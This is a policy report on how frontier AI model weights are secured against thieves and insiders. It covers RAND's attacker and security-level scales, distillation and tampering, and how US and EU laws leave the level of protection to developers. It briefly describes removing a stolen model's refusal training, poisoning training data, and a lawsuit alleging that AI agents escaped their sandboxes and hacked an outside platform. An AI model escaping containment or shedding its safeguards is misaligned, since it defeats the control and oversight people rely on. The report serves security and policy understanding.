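# Who Secures Frontier AI Models: Dependence on a Few Private Developers

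## What has to be protected, and from whom

A few private companies train the most capable AI models, usually called frontier models, and largely decide for themselves how well to guard them against spies, criminals and their own staff. On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' select committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of five of these developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He told them that no country's security and economic prospects had ever depended so heavily on the cybersecurity of a handful of firms. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and for an account of each company's defences. Reuters reporter Alexandra Alper disclosed the letters in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande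 aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

Khanna argued that if a hostile non-state group stole an advanced model, it could endanger all of humanity, and that if China stole one, it could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click. The first danger comes from what a model could do in reckless hands, and the second from rivalry between governments. A terrorist group and a national intelligence service also differ in money, people and patience, so a defence that stops one may do little against the other.

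### What a thief would take

To train a model, a developer starts with a huge set of arbitrary numbers, runs large amounts of text and other data through them, and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's predictions improve. The finished numbers are the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, is the fullest public study of how to guard them. It focuses on weights because a single set of files holds the results of all the expensive parts of building a model, which are the computing, the data and the improvements in method. It cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

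Someone who steals the weights avoids that cost and, according to RAND, needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND put the price of the computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, which are fragments of words (a thousand make about 750 words). The architecture is the plan of how the weights fit together. An engineer can memorize it, and a thief might also work it out from the weights. Although the price per word is low, running thousands of copies at once still takes a great many chips, which hampers a small gang much more than a government.

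The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Some operate outside the model, so they are not in the stolen files. The developer runs filters that screen questions and answers, and its staff watch for abuse and close accounts. Other safeguards are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Whoever holds the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, until it no longer refuses. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards this way and then redistribute the unrestricted model at scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that such an actor would face none of the legal, commercial or reputational pressure that restrains a developer.

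Once a copy of a model's weights is out, nobody can recall it. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as irreversibly leaked by 2024, citing a Meta model and one from the French company Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* nevertheless found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, perhaps because both leaks apparently came from people who had legitimate copies. The lack of publicly documented thefts is weak evidence of safety, since many of the national security experts whom Nevo and colleagues interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

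A developer has to protect its algorithmic insights as well as its weights. These are the techniques and design know-how that make its models better, and a rival could use them to train a comparable model of its own. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), found them harder to contain than weights. They are in source code, documents, chat messages, experimental systems and people's memories, and a few lines of code or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means that few employees ever know a whole method. The report concludes that, to defend against the strongest states, a developer might have to isolate its facilities and restrict remote work, travel and communication, which would seriously hinder ordinary research.

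Training data are less exclusive. RAND points out that developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, so a rival can assemble much of the same material without breaking in. Credentials matter mostly for the access they give. A customer's password lets an intruder use the model in the customer's name, and an employee's may be the first step towards the weights. That step is also one of the easier ones. RAND's experts gave even amateurs a 40 to 60 per cent chance of making progress by social engineering (tricking people into granting access) against a technology company with ordinary defences.

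### Theft, imitation, misuse and tampering

In public debate, "theft" tends to refer to several different events, which give the attacker different things and require different defences.

Someone who steals a model's weights has an exact copy of the model, which they can run, modify or pass on without the developer's knowledge. Preventing this takes ordinary security: locked systems, few copies, few people with access, and limits on how much data can leave.

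In distillation, an attacker puts a very large number of questions to a model, collects the answers and trains his own model to imitate it, without ever touching the original's weights. The technique is common and often legitimate, since a developer can use it to make a cheap small model from its own expensive large one. The House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* treats distillation as illegitimate when it involves fraudulent accounts, proxy networks, evasion of access restrictions or breaches of a company's terms of service. Tighter security around the weights does not prevent distillation, because it uses the answers the model gives to customers, so the developer has to work out which customers are not what they claim to be. In 2024, RAND's experts rated distillation as one of the harder routes, with a 40 to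 60 per cent chance of success even for the best-equipped states, though they marked this estimate as liable to change very quickly. By the time of Khanna's letters, Alper reported, OpenAI and Anthropic had described numerous cases of Chinese companies distilling their models, while few cases of stolen weights were known.

An attacker who misuses a model through an ordinary account gets only its answers, which he can use to do damage. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer can refuse his requests or close his account. A company could protect its weights perfectly and still sell help to a criminal this way.

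An attacker who tampers with a model wants it to stay in place and keep serving its users, but with a hidden change in its behaviour, made by poisoning the training data or editing the weights. Security specialists class this as a threat to integrity rather than confidentiality. RAND's 2024 study excluded both tampering and misuse through legitimate accounts, so the scale of attackers and defences set out below measures only protection against stealing and copying.

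### Who holds the weights

Khanna wrote to developers, but a developer is rarely the only party with access to a model's files. Nevo and colleagues list five settings in which a model needs protection, in rough order from training to use.

During training, the weights sit in the memory of many thousands of chips, and the developer saves copies at intervals in case a run fails. The chips and network equipment come from outside suppliers. The building may belong to a cloud provider, or to a data-centre operator from whom the cloud provider rents, and contractors maintain the cooling, the power and the machines. The second setting is research, where the developer's staff modify the trained model, creating more copies and giving more people permission to handle them. The third is internal deployment, where the company uses the model for its own work. The fourth is the public service, where customers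 send requests over the internet and the model has to be available around the clock, often from several data centres. The last is on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own equipment and the developer relies on that customer's security.

The developer controls its own staff, its own code and the list of people who may access the weights. It has to trust others for nearly everything else. It trusts the cloud provider to keep intruders out of the software beneath its own, the data-centre operator to check who walks in, and the chip supplier to ship hardware without a hidden flaw. It also trusts whoever wrote the outside code its engineers have built into their systems. RAND's experts estimated that, against a company with ordinary defences, a criminal syndicate would have a 60 to 80 per cent chance of getting closer to the weights through the services and equipment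 the company uses, and a state would have a chance of more than 80 per cent. They gave the same scores for outside code. These are estimates of the chance of progress towards the weights, not of a completed theft.

Dependence on a large cloud provider can also help a young company, which gets guards, encryption and monitoring that it could hardly build alone. Nevo and colleagues advise firms at the lowest level of security to rely on existing products rather than invent their own. They also recommend confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps the weights encrypted in memory while the model runs, so that the machine's owner cannot easily read them. A developer that uses it needs to trust the cloud provider less but the chip maker more.

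The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research indicating that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, and projects that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would take years. It also notes that security varies across the industry, with some developers committed to guarding their weights against crime syndicates and insiders and others having made no public commitment. So even complete and candid answers from Khanna's five companies would cover only part of the chain, unless each could also vouch for its landlords and suppliers.

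All of these settings are vulnerable to insiders, people with legitimate access who misuse it out of greed or grievance, or because they are being blackmailed. The experts in RAND's study disagreed about much else but generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. In a letter to AI companies dated 30 April 2026, senators asked how each company vets and monitors staff with privileged access, and whether it believed it could robustly secure its weights at present (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). They called weights an especially valuable target for the Chinese Communist Party. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026).

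### RAND's five attackers and five security levels

Calling a model "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. Nevo and colleagues therefore first defined five classes of attack operation, called operational capacity categories (OC1 to OC5), and then five security levels (SL1 to SL5). A system at a given security level can withstand operations in the category with the same number. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

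| Class of attack | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; the insider has access instead | SL3 |
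| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, ability to intercept communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is publicly known | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

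OC3 includes well-resourced terrorist organisations and industrial spies as well as crime syndicates, so the theft by a non-state actor that Khanna feared is mostly an SL3 problem. The Chinese theft he feared is an SL4 or SL5 problem, depending on how badly Beijing wants the model. Insiders are in the same class as the syndicates because the authors judged that a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, though the specific measures only partly overlap. The classes are cumulative, so a state can do anything a criminal gang can do, including bribing an employee.

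The budgets understate the gap between a gang and a state because they cover only the cost of the operation itself, and a state begins with tools, networks and agents that it has already paid for and can use again. A state also has methods nobody else has. Of the 38 routes to the weights that the report scores, nine get the lowest possible mark for every class up to OC3 and a higher one for states, by a count of the scoring table (the report's text gives eight in one place and about a dozen in another). The nine include planting a candidate in the company's hiring process, reading data from a machine's stray emissions, and armed break-in.

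The definitions of the levels get more cautious towards the top. A system at SL3 "can likely thwart" crime syndicates and insiders. At SL4 it can likely thwart most standard state operations, and at SL5 it "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations". RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so a system that thwarts most of them could still be breached. As an illustration, if a defence stops four attempts in five and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping ten in a row is about one in ten.

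The scale rests more on judgement than on measurement. The authors interviewed 32 experts, including 14 at frontier AI companies and six from national security agencies, and described the resulting scores as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. The experts agreed on what amateurs and criminals can do but disagreed about what states can do. Agreement is therefore weakest at the top of the scale, which is the part that most of the argument over private custody depends on.

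It also has no legal force. RAND is a research organisation, and its report describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", meant to inform a security team's decisions. Other researchers have still adopted the vocabulary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) lists the RAND report as its first reference, alongside US government rules for classified facilities and secure networks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) uses the levels to state its aim of helping a developer move from SL3 to SL4 by increasing the time needed for a covert theft from minutes and hours to days and years.

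The five classes of adversary in the table all consist of people, but the model itself is another possible adversary. In a November 2026 lawsuit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of AI agents escaped the protected environments where OpenAI was running them and hacked an outside platform, and that OpenAI noticed only days later. Containing a model is a separate task from preventing its theft, though the two use some of the same controls.

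### Security, access and release

RAND's scale helps in deciding how secure a given model must be, but only by providing a way to measure security. Nevo and colleagues leave developers and policymakers to decide which level each model needs, based on its capabilities, its implications for national security, and whether others can already get something comparable elsewhere.

A second decision is who may use the model, and it received much more of Washington's attention in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that it would offer Mythos, a model adept at finding security holes in software, only to a small group of partners. The Commerce Department later restricted Mythos and a related model, Fable, using its powers over exports of technology that could reach a foreign military or spy agency, according to the Office of Representative Liccardo's *Lawmakers Demand Answers*. The White House then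 asked OpenAI to limit its next model to government-approved users, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*. These measures restrict access to a model but do not make its weights more secure, and a model that few people can use lawfully may be more tempting to steal. Restrictions can also hinder defenders. In an August letter, senators noted that the company breached by OpenAI's model had to use a Chinese model for its forensic work because American ones refused too many of its requests (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

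A third decision is whether a developer may build or release a model at all. Executive Order 14409 set up a pre-release review of frontier models, which the Office of Senator Warner describes as voluntary in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block* that Anthropic told California's governor the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. The Irreplaceable Education Fund and its three co-plaintiffs want to go much further and freeze the development of increasingly advanced models. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies in San Francisco under California's unfair competition law, according to their announcement in the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop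 Development of Advanced AI*.

Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. If a court forbade a model's release, someone who broke into the developer's server could still steal the weights. A freeze on new models would not protect the weights that already exist. In some cases, however, one decision does constrain another. RAND observes that once a developer publishes a model's weights, there is no longer any value in guarding particular copies. The highest security level, SL5, also restricts how a model can be used. In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet from the most capable states, so a government that insisted on SL5 for such a model would, in practice, also be deciding who could use it.

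## What the law requires of developers and what it leaves to them

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws on how developers protect their model weights. The state laws require large developers to write down their security practices, publish them and follow them. The European law requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". None of the four specifies what kind of attacker the protection must withstand. Each law therefore leaves the level of protection to the developer, at least at first, but none allows the developers it covers to do nothing.

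The laws differ in whether they require security or only disclosure, who sets the required level of security, who checks compliance, and what the penalties are for violations. The federal government has tried several approaches since 2023, but the two that dealt most directly with model weights are no longer in effect.

### Two federal rules that did not last

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents some powers over private industry. Companies training very large models had to report to the government on their training plans, their safety tests and "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights". A company could comply by describing its protection, even if that protection was poor, but the reports would have given officials a view across the whole industry,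 roughly what Khanna sought by letter three years later. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes.

The Biden administration came closer to a security standard with an export rule that the Commerce Department published in January 2025. In most cases a company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of the most powerful closed models (those whose weights the developer has not published). The rule also set security conditions for storing such weights in other countries. But export rules govern transfers that a developer chooses to make, so this one would have done little to stop a thief from copying files from a server inside the United States. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it was withdrawing the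 rule.

### A voluntary review of what models can do

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and it is now the main federal measure on frontier models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's official text, lists protecting American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" among the country's policies, but does not require developers to provide that protection.

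The order sets up a review in several steps. Government agencies develop a classified test of how good a model is at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence service, consults other officials and decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer that has chosen to take part then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government select those partners together. Under the order, nothing in this procedure authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

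The procedure mentions security once, when it makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection". These conditions appear to cover how officials handle a developer's model rather than how the developer does. One reason for them is that, as the Congressional Research Service points out, federal systems that hold sensitive model details could themselves attract attackers.

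Testing what a model can do does not show how well its developer protects it. Suppose NSA testers give a model a hundred programs with hidden flaws and it finds ninety of them. They have learned that the model would be dangerous in the wrong hands, but the score would be the same whether the developer kept the weights on an isolated machine in a locked room or an engineer had a copy on a laptop. To assess security, the testers would have to examine the company: who can access the weights, how many copies exist, how much data can leave the network before anyone notices, how the company vets its staff and suppliers, and whether hired hackers can break in.

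Under Executive Order 14409, when a model crosses the NSA's threshold, the government asks for early access to it, but the developer's duties to protect the weights don't change. A rule could instead require stronger security once a model scores above some threshold.

National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, issued three days later, comes closer to addressing the problem. It directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include sharing information, testing systems together and giving technical support. A developer could presumably turn down any of this help.

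### What the unpublished framework leaves unknown

The agencies had finished the detailed framework for the review by the start of August 2026. In September the White House still had not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and outsiders could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the administration nor a developer has to publish the result of a review or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted its Astra model because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it.

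Because the framework is confidential, outsiders also cannot check whether it includes any requests about guarding model weights, or what those requests are. The order does not call for such requests, and a developer could refuse them without breaking the law.

There are good reasons for some of the secrecy. A developer that knew the test questions could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn which abilities most worry the US government. De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified, but argues in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) that the government can publish what triggers a review without publishing the test. Export-control rules have worked this way for decades. They set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, so that companies can work out their obligations,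 while officials keep their assessment methods secret. De Mooy also asks when the 30 days begin, what happens when they end, and how the government chose the roughly 100 organisations that had early access by August.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different problem, which publication alone would not solve. The NSA director controls both the standard and the decision on whether a given model meets it, and no outside body with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that independent research centres under government contract assess the models, with federal agencies keeping the final decision. Her proposal, like the order, is about measuring capabilities.

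"Voluntary" also needs some qualification. De Mooy points out that an executive order cannot create new mandatory rules unless it enforces powers that Congress has already granted, and she suspects that developers cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. They had seen an export-control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days that summer. But such pressure works best where officials can see what a company is doing, and while they can see a release coming, they have no routine way of finding out that a developer's server room has a weak lock.

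Developers made further promises on 29 September 2026, when Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, signed what the White House called an Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditor could examine how a company protects its weights if the company asked. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

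### California makes developers keep their own promises

The states have gone further than the federal government. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first of these state laws, and the governor approved it on 29 September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

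Such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten topics. The seventh is "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The Act does not specify any controls, require a security level on RAND's scale or any other, or describe the attacker. The legislature declared its intent "to create more transparency" and added that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

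SB 53 requires developers to comply with the security practices they publish. A developer that ignores them can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which the state's attorney general has to seek in court. Before SB 53, most of these promises were company policies that a developer could quietly neglect. The Act also prohibits a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about whether it follows its framework, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

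This arrangement favours developers that promise less. A developer that publishes a commitment to withstand criminal gangs and insiders (SL3 on RAND's scale) but manages only SL2 has broken the law, while a competitor with the same SL2 defences that promised only "measures appropriate to the risk" probably has not. A developer that finds a commitment too expensive can also change it without anyone's approval, though it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

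The Act does not define "unreleased", so it is not entirely clear which weights the clause covers. The word most naturally refers to weights that the developer has not published for download, which would include those of every closed model. But the Act also requires developers to publish a "release date" for each model they offer to customers. A company might therefore argue that a model is released once customers can use it, and that the clause does not cover its weights. A court might well reject this reading, because it would exempt the models that have copies in the most data centres.

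Nobody inspects developers under SB 53, and the Act does not require audits, although California passed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405, in 2026. The published framework is of limited help to outside critics because a developer may redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. These redactions are reasonable, since a full account of a company's defences would help attackers, but they mean that the attorney general would often depend on someone inside the company to learn of a breach.

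The Act bars companies from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of the Act to the attorney general or a federal authority, if the employee's job includes assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for such reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. A member of the security team who saw that the company was ignoring its published practices could use either route. Contractors have less protection, even though those who maintain the equipment are among the people most likely to notice a physical weakness. Late changes to the bill removed contractors from the whistleblower provisions, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee.

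### A theft that nobody has to report

Developers must tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their removal, counts as such an incident if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the best American model and secretly used them for research, without hurting anyone, the developer would not have to report it under this provision.

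The California State Assembly analysis describes amendments to SB 53 that narrowed certain kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and that cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The narrower duty spares the state from handling many minor reports. But when model weights are stolen, the harm may come months after the break-in, and a warning would be most useful in the months between. According to many of RAND's experts, such attacks rarely become public, and SB 53 does little to change that.

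The Act's definition of danger partly explains this. It defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Khanna's fear of a terrorist group with a stolen model fits this definition well, but his fear that China could wipe out the American lead in AI hardly does, since losing a technological lead does not by itself injure anyone or damage property. The legislature also specified that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property loss.

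The Act also does not apply where federal law overrides it or where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal body.

### New York gives the rules to a financial regulator

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

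The amendments brought New York's law close to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* treats the frameworks that the two states require as identical, but their wording differs slightly. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) calls for a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A very general paragraph on security might therefore meet California's requirement but not New York's.

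The RAISE Act's regulator may matter more than its wording. The law creates an oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already enforces detailed cybersecurity regulations for banks and insurers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the office has broad authority to make and enforce rules. If that authority covers the content of a developer's framework, the office could define what counts as a sufficiently detailed account of weight security, and perhaps eventually set a minimum standard. If it covers only paperwork, New York's law will be much the same as California's, but with a better-staffed office to enforce it. The penalties are somewhat higher than California's. Morrison Foerster puts them at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

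### Does Illinois require developers to protect weights?

Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as closely following California's and New York's, with a mandatory outside audit as its most notable addition.

Some lawyers think the law requires more than that. Nee, a lawyer at the health company Magellan Health, writes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (2026) that from 1 January 2027 the law requires developers "to adopt cybersecurity safeguards against theft, tampering and unauthorized access". If this reading is right, the Illinois law would be the first in America to directly require companies to protect their weights.

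The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, does not support this. From 1 January 2027, a company must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact persons. The law addresses security through the framework, which companies do not have to have in place until 1 January 2028.

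From then on, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches the same ten topics as in California, including the same clause on unreleased weights. This creates a limited duty to protect those weights, because a company must have practices in order to describe and implement them, and must follow them once they are published. But the Act sets no minimum standard for those practices.

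The developer therefore decides what is adequate. Its framework has to explain how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the developer carries out that review itself. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, but the Act gives neither the attorney general nor the state's emergency management agency the power to reject a framework as too weak.

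The yearly audit, which also starts in 2028, considerably improves the checks on developers. The developer hires an outside auditor whose fee may not depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted ones, and reports on whether the company has "substantially complied" and how good its internal controls are. For example, if a developer's framework limits the ability to copy the weights to a few dozen employees, the auditor can check how many employees have that access.

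An auditor who thinks that a few dozen is far too many has less basis for objecting, because the audit measures compliance with the Act, which means compliance with the developer's own text. The Act also requires the auditor to have experience with people who have "technical expertise in the safety of frontier models", but it does not mention expertise in cybersecurity, which is a different field. The developer may redact the report to protect its cybersecurity, even in the copy that state officials obtain on request, so the officials may never see the pages on security.

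Illinois requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Both states define an incident the same way, so a theft of model weights counts only if someone is hurt. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the Senate passed it, caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and allows only the attorney general to sue.

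### Europe requires "adequate" protection

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only one of these laws that explicitly requires developers to secure their models. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. These providers must "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, so a company with weak defences would be in breach even if it disclosed them accurately.

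The Act does not define "adequate". Its introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but are not binding, mention theft, leaks and unauthorised access among the threats, and suggest securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. For more precise guidance, developers have to turn to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Others have to show this in another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

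Under that chapter, each signatory defines a "Security Goal" specifying which attackers its defences are meant to stop. So in Europe, too, the developer sets the level of security, though within limits. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers, insiders, and "other expected threat actors", and it must account for the current and likely future capabilities of the company's models. The list does not name state actors, so the developer initially judges whether a foreign intelligence service is an "expected" attacker. A company with one of the world's most capable models would struggle to argue that such a service is not, but it could still choose how much of a state's effort it meant to withstand. The gap between RAND's SL4 and SL5 shows how much room that leaves.

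The code is much more specific about methods than any of the American laws. An appendix lists objectives and measures, including control over access to stored weights, protection against insiders, and outside testing of the defences. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It may also drop the security commitment for a model less capable than one whose weights anybody can already download.

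EU law differs most from the American state laws in letting a regulator challenge the developer's judgment. Since August 2026 the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, including about security, and fine a company that refuses or gives wrong answers. It can also evaluate a model itself, require a developer to take measures to comply, and in serious cases restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. In principle, then, the Commission could find a developer's Security Goal too low to be "adequate". Until the Commission or a court rules on what that word means, developers have only the code to guide them.

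### The texts side by side

| Text | Security or only disclosure? | Who sets the level? | Who checks? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023; revoked January 2025) | Disclosure to the government of "measures taken to protect those model weights" | Developer | Federal officials, from the developer's reports | Those of the Defense Production Act |
| US export rule (January 2025; withdrawn May 2025) | Licence for sending closed weights abroad, with security conditions for storage there | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Those of export-control law |
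| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Neither; a "voluntary framework" for access to models | Nobody, as far as weights are concerned | NSA tests capabilities only | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary promises on internal controls | Signatory companies | External auditor | None |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developer must "write, implement, comply with" its own framework | Developer | Attorney general, with help from employees | $1 million per violation |
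| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same duty, with a framework that "describes in detail" | Developer, perhaps subject to the regulator's rules | Office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audit from January 2028) | Same duty as in California | Developer | Yearly outside auditor; attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million |
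| EU AI Act, Article 55 (enforceable since August 2026) | Security: "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" | Developer first, then the Commission if it disagrees | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the duties do. A $1 million fine is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The European maximum for a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $600 million. An American attorney general could allege several violations at once, but would need a great many to reach a comparable sum.

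The state laws could become stricter without new legislation. The first topic in the California, New York and Illinois frameworks is how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If a recognised body published a standard for protecting model weights, every large developer would have to explain publicly how it was responding to the standard, and any developer that promised to meet it would have to do so. The European Act's requirements could become stricter in a similar way, because developers may rely on the code only until a harmonised European standard replaces it.

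## The case for letting developers set their own security

American law lets developers decide how strong an attacker their defences must withstand, and the Trump administration has kept it that way. The arguments for this come mainly from developers and sympathetic commentators.

One argument is that developers know more than officials do. A Semafor journalist, commenting on the White House's unpublished review, wrote that there is "a lot more study and knowledge of AI safety in the private sector" than in government. He compared the field to aviation in the 1920s, when it would take decades more learning to make flying safe. On this view, officials have no better standard to impose. The argument is especially strong for security, because a developer's engineers should know where the copies of the weights are, who needs them, and which control would halt a training run. A regulator would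 have to learn most of this from the companies.

Developers also have a motive to protect their expensive property, and some argue that the companies' own policies strengthen it. If a company has promised not to release a model until its safeguards are ready, slow security work costs it sales. Anthropic made this argument in 2025, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Prompts Safeguards at Anthropic*. "We really don't want to impact customers," its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told the magazine. It is unclear whether this motive is strong enough to make developers pay for defences against a foreign intelligence service.

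Another argument for letting developers set their own security is that they can change their rules quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a whole day to say hello. He writes that in four years models went from struggling with a line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic has published nine versions of its safety framework since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026, a pace no legislature could match. The latest version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says the company stopped writing detailed requirements for future models because it had found that "providing a specific list of controls is overly rigid".

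Finally, Anthropic argues that if one company paused to improve its protections while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei estimates the leading American developers are a few months apart and American models are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A rule that delayed work for half a year could use up much of that lead. But a theft could do so much faster, so the argument supports quick and flexible security more than light security.

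Few people who make these arguments want to leave everything to the companies. Anthropic writes in the same policy that outside bodies should ultimately judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Its legislative proposals include security requirements for weights, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. So the industry mostly argues for flexibility, and for relying on developers' own frameworks until something better exists.

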